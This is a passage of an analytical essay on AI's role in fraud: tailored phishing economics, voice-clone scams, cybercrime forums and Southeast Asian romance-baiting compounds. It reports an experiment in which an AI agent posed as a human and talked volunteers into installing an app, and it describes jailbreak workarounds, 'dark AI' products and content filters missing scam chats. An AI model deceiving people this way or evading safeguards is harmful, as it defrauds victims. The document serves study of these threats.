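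An attacker who already sends generic emails gains only the extra clicks that tailoring brings. At $3.20 a click and a 6.1-point gain in click rate, automatic tailoring earns about 16 cents more per person than a generic email, after paying 3 cents for the tailoring. The attacker would have to write to nearly 100,000 people before the extra earnings covered $16,120, which is a small number for spam but a lot of people to research.

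### How good can a generic email be?

Heiding and colleagues based their estimates partly on their own trial of 101 people, most of them students or others connected to universities. The participants had signed up for a study of targeted marketing emails and given their affiliation and field. A quarter received ordinary spam, lightly edited to get past filters, and 12% of them clicked. The click rate was 54% both for emails designed by human experts and for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when people could correct the system's work.

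AI had apparently caught up with the experts. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study that Heiding also led, reported click rates of 30% to 44% for GPT's emails and 69% to 79% for emails that followed an expert method. The newer system found accurate and sufficient information about 88% of its targets and researched the wrong person in 4% of cases. The researchers would have left 71% of its emails unchanged, up from 25% of the AI emails in the earlier round.

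The experts, however, used one email that would suit almost anyone at a university, about a cross-disciplinary research project with a limited number of places, while the AI system wrote about each person's own projects and interests. The experts' email did as well as the AI's, although the sender needed to know little more than that the recipients were academics. If that is true more widely, there is little reason to tailor emails, however easy it becomes.

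The evidence for this is thin. A formatting error made the link display differently in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of the people who received those, 72% clicked, compared with 38% of the other 13. With about 25 people in each group, the trial is too small to show whether individual tailoring beats a good email for academics, though it does show a large advantage over ordinary spam.

The two trials give very different estimates of that advantage, 42 points and about 5. The people in the smaller trial had agreed to receive emails and had told the researchers what they worked on, which helped the AI system to identify them. The staff in Braunschweig had just read a warning. Criminals write to people who have neither agreed to receive emails nor just been warned, so the true figure may lie in between. The larger trial seems the better guide to what an attacker could earn, because the attacker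 there started with only an email address.

### One fact about each person

A tailored email may contain little research. For *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) worked with the security team of a large American university, which sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees. The emails all came from internal addresses, as they would if an attacker had taken over an account.

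One email appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor and asked for information about professional development. A second invited people to reserve glasses for a solar eclipse that the university was planning events for. A third offered a remote job and came from an employee the recipient did not know. GPT-4 wrote one version of each email, and a communications professional wrote the other.

| Subject of the email | Clicked | Entered data |
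|---|---|---|
| Request from own supervisor | 21.5% | 10.9% |
| Eclipse glasses | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| Job offer | 4.7% | 1.1% |

The supervisor email was essentially the same for every recipient. The only knowledge it used about each target was who reported to whom, which the university published in its directory. It was still the most successful of the three attacks, and ten times as many people entered data in response to it as to the job offer. The click rate was 21.7% for the professional's version and 21.3% for GPT-4's, so AI added nothing here that a competent writer couldn't supply. GPT-4 did write the more effective eclipse email.

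Half of the people who clicked on the supervisor's request then entered data, compared with 23% of those who clicked on the job offer. A click on a tailored email may therefore be worth about twice as much to an attacker. The break-even values above assume that all clicks are worth the same, so they may understate the case for tailoring.

Some of the difference must be due to the subject, because a form about professional development is more ordinary at work than a surprise job offer. Luck also helped, because several people had talked to their supervisor about professional development earlier the same day. The sender didn't know this, but a common enough topic will match some people's circumstances by chance, and an attacker who writes to thousands of people can count on that.

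Employees who supervised others are probably worth more to a fraudster. Only three of 444 clicked on the job offer, while 19% clicked on the request from their own supervisor and 14% clicked on the eclipse email. The eclipse email required no facts about them as individuals, only the knowledge that their university was holding an event, which weakens the case for tailoring messages to valuable targets.

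The hardest part of this attack is getting an internal address to send from. An attacker can easily copy the names from a directory but first has to take over someone's account, and making research easier does not make that takeover easier. In a survey of 34 people who had entered data, the average agreement that the internal address had influenced them was 4.77 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for the email's urgency.

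### Has tailored phishing become routine?

By 2026 criminals were using AI to tailor phishing emails in large campaigns. In April, Microsoft described one campaign that it considered a marked escalation from a similar one in February 2025. The attackers used generative AI to write emails for particular victims and automated most of the attack. According to THE Journal's *AI-Driven Campaign Compromises Accounts More Effectively than Traditional Phishing Attacks* (2026), they usually began their research 10 to 15 days before sending the emails, which matched the victims' roles. Matching a role may take much less knowledge than writing for one person, since an attacker could send the same email to every accounts clerk.

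Criminals could also buy such tools ready-made. Paubox, an email security company, reports that EvilTokens, a phishing service that included AI-written emails, went on sale in February 2026 for $600 to $1,500. Within five weeks its users had broken into accounts at more than 340 organisations. If a $1,500 subscription tailored emails as well as the Braunschweig system, a buyer would need to email about 9,000 people for the extra clicks to cover the price, compared with nearly 100,000 to cover the cost of building a system. This fits the pattern of techniques spreading once somebody sells them cheaply.

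*'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) says in its summary that AI allowed "personalization at an unprecedented level". The 1,380% rise in its headline is the increase in device code attacks, in which the victim enters a code on a genuine login page and unknowingly lets the attacker in. That figure doesn't measure personalization, since the attacks could have increased just as much if every email had been identical.

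Generic phishing was still widespread at the same time. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft Warns of Global Phishing Campaign Stealing Authentication Tokens* (2026) describes a mid-April campaign that went to more than 35,000 people in 26 countries. The emails were all about a supposed violation of the company's code of conduct. The attackers put considerable technical work into getting past multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, but their story could fit anyone with an employer.

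Sandle (2026), in *AI is making phishing harder to spot*, wrote in November that phishing was moving away from crude mass emails towards highly personalised approaches. That may be right, but it is a claim about the share of attacks that are tailored, so individual campaigns can't establish it, however large they are. That share started very low. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 Barracuda report in which spear phishing made up 0.1% of phishing emails but was behind 66% of data breaches. The share could have grown tenfold since then and still be 1% of phishing emails, although the damage might have grown a lot.

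Evidence up to late 2026 shows that tailored phishing is cheap and that some criminals use AI for it on a large scale, but not that most phishers routinely tailor their messages.

Defenders may slow the change. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 381 emails for suspiciousness, and it caught about 97% of the phishing, including every AI-written email. Screening an email cost less than a cent, which is cheaper than tailoring one. But defenders have to screen legitimate emails too. The university in the study by Bethany and colleagues delivered 30 million emails in 90 days, and screening all of them at these prices would cost between $90,000 and $270,000. Claude also cleared all 18 legitimate emails in the test, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which no organisation would accept.

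Criminals may also be content with generic emails. Before language models were widely used, Ho and colleagues looked for phishing from hijacked accounts in 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations (summarised by Bethany and colleagues). Most of the attackers sent generic text, although they could have read the account owner's email and tailored a message to each contact. A significant share of the attacks still led to more hijacked accounts. If the attackers used generic text because reading a mailbox took too long, AI should already be changing their behaviour, but if they used it because it worked well enough, faster research gives them little reason to change.

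## Voice-clone fraud: a case where tailored attacks may have come first

AI has spread further in spam than in business email compromise, which fits the ordering claim. Phone fraud seems to have developed in the opposite order. The earliest known voice-clone frauds, in 2019 and 2020, targeted specific companies, and the best-known mass call in a cloned voice came only in 2024.

### What a fraudster needs

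A voice clone is a synthetic voice that imitates a real person, made from a recording of that person. To get money with it, a fraudster usually also has to know who trusts the voice and how to reach them. A clone of someone's daughter is useful for deceiving her family and friends but hardly anyone else. But using a cloned voice doesn't by itself make an attack tailored. Millions of people recognise a president's voice, so a caller can play the same message to all of them.

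Fraudsters need much less audio than they used to. In 2016 Adobe demonstrated software that required about 20 minutes of speech, and in January 2023 Microsoft researchers described a system that could imitate a voice from three seconds. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which three seconds of audio produced a clone with an 85% match to the original voice, though a match score doesn't measure how many listeners the clone would deceive.

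Researchers who test clones on listeners have generally used more than three seconds of audio. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used about four minutes of each speaker's speech and found that clones could sound as real as human voices. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) made each clone from a single clip, typically about 12 seconds long, and many people have posted a video longer than that.

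Cloning has also become cheap and easy. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) report in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that a magician and hypnotist was paid $150 to make the audio. The cloning service he used cost as little as $5 a month. Even if the call reached only 10,000 people, the audio cost 1.5 cents per person.

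Finding out whom to call has not become easier to the same extent. A scammer may find many recordings of a teenager's voice on social media but not her mother's phone number.

### Frauds on companies

In March 2019 an executive at a British energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company and asked for an urgent payment to a supplier. The firm lost $243,000. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) describes the case as the first widely reported fraud of its kind. The firm's insurer, which made the case public, believed the caller had used commercial software.

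In early 2020 someone imitating a company director obtained $35 million. Many accounts, including *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats*, describe the victim as a bank in the United Arab Emirates. The case came to light in October 2021 through a request to an American court for help in tracing the money. That request instead describes the victim as a company, whose branch manager thought he recognised the director's voice. The manager also received emails about a supposed acquisition, and he sent the money on the instructions of a lawyer said to be handling it.

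In January 2024, fraudsters targeted Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer, and then joined a video call on which all the other participants were fake. The employee sent the fraudsters about $25 million. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from public videos, so the call may not have used live deepfakes, which change an impostor's face or voice into another person's in real time.

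The US Department of Justice describes a clearer example of a live deepfake in allegations about the American subsidiary of a telecommunications company. Insiders there had been collecting the salary of an employee who left in 2020. When human resources asked for a video exit interview in 2025, an impostor appeared on the call with the former employee's face. The insiders already knew the employee and the company, so the deception took no research.

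The largest of these cases became public in November 2026, with the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI.) According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the indictment accuses three people of targeting thousands of companies over more than a year and a half and stealing about $129 million. Someone in the accounts department would receive an email about a confidential transaction that appeared to come from the chief executive, then a phone or video call in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes face. The employee was then told to contact a lawyer at a major firm, whom the group also impersonated. None of this has come to trial, and extradition requests for all three are pending.

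The story closely resembles the one from 2020, with its secret deal and its lawyer, but it was used on more targets. The group could reuse the story and replace the names, the voice and the employee to contact, which is much less work than planning each fraud from scratch. They may not have cloned a voice for every company, since they could have waited to see who answered the first email.

If the group targeted 2,000 companies, it took an average of $64,500 per company, including those that paid nothing. If it targeted 10,000, the average was $12,900. At either average, a fraudster could spend days researching each company and still make a profit. The victims included hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company.

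### Families and officials

Reports of cloned voices in calls to families became common in 2023. In January of that year, Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter sobbing, and then a man demanding a ransom. Her daughter was safe, and DeStefano paid nothing. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) covers another such call.

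The sums can be small. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who transferred 95,990 rupees, roughly $1,000, for a supposed hospital emergency after a call from someone who sounded exactly like an acquaintance.

In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. That summer the State Department told its diplomats that an impostor had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. The government reported no successful deception. Local officials are also useful to impersonate, because a single clone of a sheriff's voice could be used for calls to a whole county. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) reports a case from October 2026.

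| Case | What the caller had to know | Evidence of cloning |
|---|---|---|
| British energy firm, 2019 | The parent company's chief executive, his voice and who took orders from him | The insurer's opinion |
| Company branch, 2020 | The director's voice and who could make large payments | Emirati investigators' conclusion |
| Family emergencies, from 2023 | A relative's voice and the family's phone number, if the voice was a clone | Usually only the victim's impression |
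| Biden robocall, 2024 | Which voters to call | Conclusive, since investigators identified the maker |
| Arup, 2024 | Several colleagues' faces and voices, and who made payments | Statements by the police and the company |
| US officials, 2025 | The private contact details of people the officials dealt with | Statements by the US government |
| Companies worldwide, charged in 2026 | Each chief executive's name and voice, and who worked in accounts | Prosecutors' allegations |

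### Did the victims hear a clone?

The man in Kolkata contacted his acquaintance and learned that the acquaintance had not called him. This shows that somebody impersonated the acquaintance, but not that the impostor used AI. Fraudulent callers were pretending to be grandchildren in trouble before voice cloning existed. A caller can open with "Grandma, it's me" and wait for the victim to supply a name. A victim who later reads about voice cloning may well conclude that the caller used it.

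Research on listeners suggests that conclusion would be unreliable. In the largest recent study, by Tang and Groh, 1,290 people listened to pairs of recordings and judged whether both came from the same speaker. The speakers were 100 American public figures, balanced by sex, age and accent group. When a pair involved two speakers, both came from the same group.

| What listeners compared with a real recording | Judged to be the same speaker |
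|---|---|
| Another real recording of the speaker | 69% |
| A clone of the speaker | 59% |
| A real recording of someone similar | 26% |
| A clone of someone similar | 27% |

Listeners rejected the clone 41% of the time, but they also rejected the speaker's real voice 31% of the time, so the clone was only ten points less convincing than the real person. In about a quarter of judgments, listeners thought that two different but similar speakers were the same person. An impostor of the right age, sex and accent could therefore deceive some people without any technology, especially over a bad line.

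The listeners could not usually name the speaker, even from a list of four. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people are much better at matching voices they know, so a mother would probably do better than these listeners. But the listeners were calm and had a real recording to compare with, whereas she has only her memory and thinks her daughter is in danger. The study also relied mainly on one commercial cloning system, and its ten most active listeners made 30% of the judgments, although leaving them out did not change the ranking of the researchers' speech models.

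Barrington and colleagues found clones more convincing in absolute terms. They cloned the voices of 220 ordinary people, and 304 listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person about 80% of the time. Most listeners were right every time when both recordings were real and came from one person. Listeners rarely confused different people with similar voices, perhaps because each speaker had made all their recordings for the same project, whereas Tang and Groh used interviews and podcasts.

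A separate group of 300 people heard one voice at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They were right about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, when guessing would have given 50%, so they mistook about a third of the real voices for AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, a much smaller study of scam calls, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had 22 people judge 16 recordings. Most of them thought that five of the eight human recordings were AI. The synthetic voices in that study did not imitate anyone in particular, so it is weak evidence about clones, but it is another reason to doubt a victim's certainty that the caller was a machine.

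Listening more carefully may not help. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not make them better at identifying it. Software does better but also makes mistakes. In one experiment in *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, a detector gave four of 20 cloned recordings less than a 20% chance of being fake, including two sent over WhatsApp. Most victims of phone fraud also don't have a recording to test.

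The company cases have better evidence because insurers, police or prosecutors looked into them, but nobody has published a forensic analysis of the 2019 call. If that caller was just a good mimic, the first documented case of voice-clone fraud would date from 2020 or later, though it would still be a fraud on one company.

### Does this refute the ordering claim?

The fair comparison for these frauds is a call in which a synthetic voice reads everyone the same script to get money. The Biden call used a cloned voice on a mass audience, but it aimed to keep people from voting, so we can't use its date to determine whether tailored fraud came before mass fraud.

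Fraudsters were playing ordinary recorded messages to millions of people long before 2019. Some probably switched to AI voices at some point, but it is hard to say when, because the people who answered had no reason to notice or care. These callers had little to gain from AI, because the same recording works equally well on every call. A fraudster who needs to sound like a particular chief executive gains much more from AI. Uplift therefore explains the early company frauds better than the ordering claim does.

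A defender of the ordering claim could answer that cloning tools were expensive in 2019, so only rich targets were worth attacking. The dates fit this fairly well, since the family calls appeared around the time cloning became cheap. But if the insurer was right about commercial software, the tools may not have been very expensive even then. And if tool costs did decide the order, they mattered more than target-specific knowledge, so knowledge alone was a poor predictor.

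Uneven reporting may also distort the record. A company that loses $243,000 tells its insurer, but a family that loses $1,000 may tell nobody, so there could have been dozens of cloned-voice calls to families before 2019 that never reached a newspaper. Those calls would also have been tailored, so finding them would not support the claim that generic attacks come first. That would take evidence of early generic calls. A mass campaign in a recognisable voice is very hard to keep secret, so only mass calls in an anonymous AI voice could have gone unrecorded for years.

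The best defence of the ordering claim is that these frauds took less research than they seem to. Chief executives give interviews and speak at conferences, and companies publish their names and roles, so both the recording and the relationship are public. To imitate a child, a fraudster has to find the child's voice and connect it to a parent's phone number. If the ordering claim is about how hard the knowledge is to get, fraudsters should have imitated executives before family members, as they did. The employee on the phone may also have spoken to the chief executive only once or twice, which makes a clone harder to recognise.

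This reply doesn't explain why the known cases involving politicians came years after the first company frauds, since politicians' voices are even easier to find. Some of the information needed for the company frauds also wasn't public. The caller in 2020 had to know which manager could send $35 million and what kind of deal that manager would believe, which is far more than a robocaller needs to know. The reply may explain why fraud involving executives came before fraud involving families, but it doesn't show that generic attacks came before tailored ones.

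The cases fit the shift claim somewhat better. The early frauds took hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars from single companies. By 2026 a group was allegedly targeting thousands of firms, and a man in Kolkata lost about $1,000. Falling break-even values would produce this pattern. But the evidence is weakest for the smallest cases, because they depend on victims' impressions of a voice, and news coverage has given people a reason to report an old kind of fraud as voice cloning.

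### Automated calls

So far a person has usually had to do some of the talking. In the scheme charged in 2026, one defendant allegedly played the lawyer, reading from a handwritten script. The Biden call was automated but could not answer questions.

Researchers have shown that a machine can also hold the conversation. Bhatti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Figueiredo and colleagues combined a language model with synthetic speech, and the system obtained sensitive information from participants at substantial rates. Around the same time, Badhe built an AI agent that could keep a scam conversation going over many turns. These systems were demonstrations, and a machine did not conduct the whole fraud in any of the cases above.

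It is harder to say whether cloned-voice fraud has become routine with people still on the line. The group charged in 2026 apparently treated it as everyday work, but that is only one group. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission warned families about cloned voices in November 2026. The warning shows official concern but does not show how often such calls happen. India recorded 2.8 million cyber-fraud complaints in 2025, but according to Seth its government publishes no separate figure for voice cloning.

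Automation would save a fraudster the time spent talking, but each new victim would still require another voice recording and another relationship to exploit, unless the cloned voice was a famous one. Generic scam calls need neither, so they may well be fully automated first.

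## Scams: what fraudsters have adopted and what they have left alone

Fraudsters' own discussions give a wider view of what they do than the frauds that reach court or the news, which are not a fair sample. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied 97,895 cybercrime forum threads that contained AI-related words, from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025.

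### What forum users do with AI

The researchers used a topic model, which groups texts with similar content, to sort the threads into 122 topics, and judged 11 of these to be about AI. They also read 3,203 threads by hand: 300 drawn at random, 300 drawn from across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as discussions of "vibe coding", which means getting AI to write software from plain instructions. The model's selection was misleading because the other two samples contained uses of AI that were absent from it and far more common than coding.

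Most of these uses were in schemes that earn very little per attempt. Search spammers, who fill websites with text to attract visitors and advertising money, had AI write the text. Their income was already falling, partly because Google had started to answer searches with AI summaries, and they hoped to make up the loss by publishing more pages. Others used AI to run social media bots or produce e-books for sale, often earning a few hundred dollars a week.

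None of these schemes requires facts about a particular person, so the early use of AI in them fits the ordering claim. But AI has seen almost no use in other attacks that need equally little knowledge. Knocking a website offline by flooding it with traffic, for example, requires little more than its address. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using AI for this, or for managing the hijacked computers that send the traffic. They also found no market for AI services that set up servers or turn stolen funds into cash. Target-specific knowledge can't explain why search spammers adopted AI and these attackers didn't.

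The researchers' explanation is that much of cybercrime was already automated. Offenders buy or copy ready-made scripts, and AI adds little to a script that already works. But a spam website constantly needs new text. The schemes that adopted AI also depended on volume before language models existed, because each page or bot earned little. In Anderson and colleagues' account of criminal innovation, competition eventually limits how far such a scheme can grow, and forum users were already complaining of crowded markets.

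### Why novices gained so little

Hughes and colleagues found that AI helped people who could already program more than it helped beginners, even though it can supply technical knowledge that beginners lack. Those who could program saved time on routine coding. Beginners often could not tell what was wrong with the code they got, and ready-made scripts suited them better.

Some sellers offered "dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime and free of safety restrictions. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners succeeded with these products. One product's apparent developers admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT or a free model. From late 2024, users also complained that ways around mainstream chatbots' safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within about a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards limit large-scale misuse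 even when a determined person can get past them.

In the second quarter of 2023, one seller advertised a service that would turn a photograph of any woman into a fake nude for $1 a picture. This case is harder to fit into the ordering claim, because the misuse is tailored to a victim but the customer needs only one photograph of her and may already have it. Target-specific knowledge can be so easy to get that it doesn't delay the misuse. The researchers take the existence of a paid service as a sign that most people could not easily make such images themselves, and suggest tracking the price to see how well safeguards are working.

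Some people on the forums who run romance scams or sell sexual chats under a false identity used AI to talk to more people at once, while others used it to produce more convincing material for fewer. Several recommended moving to personal, handcrafted conversations at higher prices, saying that customers and victims had become suspicious of automated messages and that some had turned to AI companions instead. If this move spread, the share of tailored scams would rise, as the shift claim predicts, but not because facts about victims had become easier to obtain.

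### What the forums miss

Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and closed groups and organised gangs may behave differently. The researchers say their data offer little direct insight into AI fraud against companies. They argue that if AI had transformed cybercrime, guides and tools would have appeared for sale on the forums, as happened with earlier techniques. This inference is reasonable for methods that people can profit from selling, but weaker for a gang that makes more money by keeping its methods to itself.

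The topic counts are also too low. The 11 AI topics never had more than 100 threads in a month, but when the researchers checked six forum sections devoted to AI, they found that the model had failed to assign 43.7% of the threads to any topic. The data end on 10 December 2025, so they don't cover any changes that better AI agents may have caused in 2026.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) counted mentions of AI on Dread, a dark-web forum, and found 83 in the 58 months before ChatGPT's release and 1,019 in the 35 months after, an increase from 1.4 to 29 a month. A mention may be a question, a boast or a link to a news story, so the increase is evidence of interest in AI but only weak evidence of how many fraudsters use it.

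### When the victim supplies the facts

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends someone online, gains their trust over weeks or months, and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. Organised gangs run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked people do much of the work. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and the rest included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

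The first message is usually generic, such as a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. If the recipient answers, the worker has to find out their name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team uses the answers to decide whether the person is worth pursuing, and the worker then uses them to build a relationship, for example by claiming to share the victim's interests. Once the victim trusts the worker, a senior member of the gang takes over and gets the money. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

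A romance-baiting scam starts as a generic attack and becomes a tailored one. The gang's workers learn about each target by spending time talking to them, and need hardly any research. This makes the ordering claim ambiguous. Romance-baiting should be among the first scams to adopt AI if the claim refers to what an attacker must know before making contact, but among the last if it refers to everything the attacker must know before the victim pays.

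Gressel and colleagues began asking interviewees about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they asked said they used ChatGPT in their daily work.

| Stage of the scam | What the scammer knows | Use of AI in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Often only a phone number or an online profile | Trials of AI-written greetings, each worded differently |
| Weeks of conversation | Whatever the victim has said | Routine use for translating, polishing and drafting replies, and for short video calls with a swapped face |
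| Taking the money | The victim's finances and how much they trust the scammer | Left to senior staff, because mistakes would be too costly |

"Routine" here means that at least three-quarters of the 34 insiders reported the practice, while fewer than 35% reported the trials. AI had become an everyday aid in the tailored part of the scam before it was common in the generic part, the reverse of what the ordering claim predicts. This is probably because AI saves more work in the tailored part, where workers have to write a new reply to every victim, than in the generic part, where they can paste the same greeting each time.

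The order is different for full automation. The researchers had heard of gangs that automated the first contact, but of none that had handed the whole conversation to AI. So scammers used AI to assist with tailored work before generic work, but they automated generic work first. A forecaster who did not say whether assistance or automation counts as adoption could claim to be right either way.

### What keeps people in the job

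Gressel and colleagues mapped a scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar. Around 87% of the staff handled first contact and conversations, mostly by following scripts. A language model could do much of this work, but insiders said trafficked workers still cost less than access to one. In Squire's patio furniture test, a conversation cost pennies, but it was short and about a delivery fee. A romance scam needs weeks of messages, and a gang that holds its workers captive pays very little for their labor.

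The remaining 13%, about 40 people, took the victims' money, laundered it, maintained the technology and managed everyone else. If AI produced ten times as many trusting victims, these people would soon have more work than they could handle. Their time, like the supply of money mules, limits how much the gang gains from using AI to talk to victims.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could win someone's trust. They recruited volunteers for a study of how people form relationships online and asked them to text two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that pretended to be human. Both followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, although the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

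Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the app the AI suggested and 18% installed the one the human suggested. They also trusted the AI significantly more overall, though the difference on a separate measure of reliability could have been due to chance. Some suspected they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses.

The gap in compliance amounts to about six people. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, which some volunteers may have preferred. These partners had six hours of training, while a worker in a scam compound may have months of practice and faces punishment for missing a quota. The trial shows that a 2025 model could maintain a friendship for a week with people who had agreed to keep talking. It is much weaker evidence that the model would outperform a real scammer, and installing a free app is a far smaller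 commitment than handing over savings.

The same researchers tested three commercial content filters on 250 AI-written romance-baiting conversations, and none correctly identified a single one. Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter, flagged 97.6% of conversations from a tax scam, which contain threats and urgent demands. A friendly chat about someone's day contains nothing to flag. Hughes and colleagues' point about safeguards may therefore hold for malicious code and sexual images but not for romance baiting, most of which a model can carry out without writing anything that looks harmful.

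### The compounds in 2026

United Nations officials have confirmed that gangs in Southeast Asia use AI, but have published less about how much of the work it does. According to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime documented the use of generative AI, deepfakes and automated fraud. McPherson, who covered the report for Reuters in July 2026, writes that the office expects gangs to adopt AI agents that find and deceive victims more independently. This forecast suggests that such agents were not yet common.

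The gangs were also still hiring. The office found people from at least 80 countries and territories in the compounds, and job advertisements aimed at speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and several other European languages. Insiders had told Gressel and colleagues that ChatGPT let workers write to victims in languages they did not speak. If writing with ChatGPT were enough, gangs would have little reason to recruit German speakers. The gangs may want these speakers for phone calls, or to check what the model writes.

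AI also appeals to fraudsters for reasons unrelated to knowledge of the victim. Bloomberg's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) quotes Interpol officials who describe gangs using cheap AI tools to reach more people and move quickly to new targets and locations. Software is easier to move than a building full of workers, which police can raid, so a crackdown on compounds could speed up automation even if the cost of AI stayed the same.

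The UN office estimates that people in East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand lost between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion to scams in 2025. Its estimate for 2023, reported in TechRadar's *UN warns massive billion-dollar fraud networks are on the rise*, was $18 billion to $37 billion and covered only East and Southeast Asia. Because the estimates cover different regions, we can't use them to calculate how fast losses grew. Both also include losses from scams that used AI and scams that didn't, without separating the two.

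### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI tries to separate AI-related complaints from the rest. In 2025 it labelled 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints as AI-related. Victims in these cases lost $893 million, out of nearly $20.9 billion in total losses.

| 2025 complaints to the FBI | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of the type | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
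| All types | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19 million | 0.9% |

AI's share of losses is about twice its share of complaints, but this is weak evidence that AI makes fraud more lucrative. The difference comes almost entirely from investment fraud, which is expensive with or without AI and makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. When investment fraud is excluded, the average loss is about $14,500 in AI-related complaints and $13,100 in all complaints.

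The label depends on whether the complaint refers to AI, so the count misses some cases and can include others in which the criminal used no AI. Someone who lost money to a fund that claimed to trade with AI would probably mention that in the complaint, and the FBI's definition would cover it. This could be one reason investment fraud is so far ahead of the other types.

The breakdown is also incomplete. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, but the types it lists cover only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints. About 40% are missing from the breakdown, compared with 24% of all complaints, so the shares for individual types are probably too low.

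Most victims also never complain. *The Trajectory of Romance Scams in the U.S* (2024) cites a US Federal Trade Commission estimate that only 2% to 6.7% of fraud against older people gets reported. The FBI's total is good evidence that tens of thousands of people thought AI was relevant to what happened to them, but we can't infer from it what share of fraud uses AI, or whether the criminals used AI to reach more people or to learn more about each one.

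### Did fraud jump when ChatGPT came out?

The FBI's AI figures cover only one year. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for a change over time in total reports of malicious activity, whether or not anyone had mentioned AI. Their method, an interrupted time series, fits a trend to the data before an event and tests whether the level or the slope changes afterwards. The event was ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and the model was

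weekly reports = a + b × (week number) + c × (1 after the release, 0 before) + d × (weeks since the release)

Here, c is a sudden jump at the release and d is a change in the slope.

The analysis covered two websites. AbuseIPDB collects reports of internet addresses involved in hacking, spam and similar activity, and Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams. On AbuseIPDB, weekly reports jumped by an estimated 1.12 million, about a quarter above the level that the earlier trend had reached. Their growth then slowed slightly, but this change was not statistically significant. On Chainabuse, weekly reports jumped by an estimated 722, an increase of about three-quarters, and then grew faster than before.

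Both jumps are too large to be chance variation around a straight line, but ChatGPT may not have caused them. The model's estimate of the release's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, had gone bankrupt less than three weeks before the release, which could have affected both the number of scams and people's willingness to report them. Luu and Samuel found that the result for Chainabuse held up when they took Bitcoin's price into account, but the price doesn't reflect every effect of the collapse. The number of reports also depends on how many people use the websites. Companies can connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB, so reports could rise because more companies had done so.

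A control series, meaning a similar count that ChatGPT should not have affected, would help. If reports of street robbery had also jumped that week, for example, a change in reporting would be the more likely explanation. Luu and Samuel mention that a control can strengthen this method, but the model they report does not include one.

The timing is also hard to explain. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, threads about bypassing safeguards and reselling access to OpenAI's models became more common only some months after the release. If ChatGPT caused an immediate jump of a million reports a week, criminals must have been using it on a huge scale before they had discussed it much. And even if it did cause the jump, we couldn't tell from total reports whether criminals were sending more identical messages or tailoring more of them.

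## Influence operations: whether knowing the audience pays

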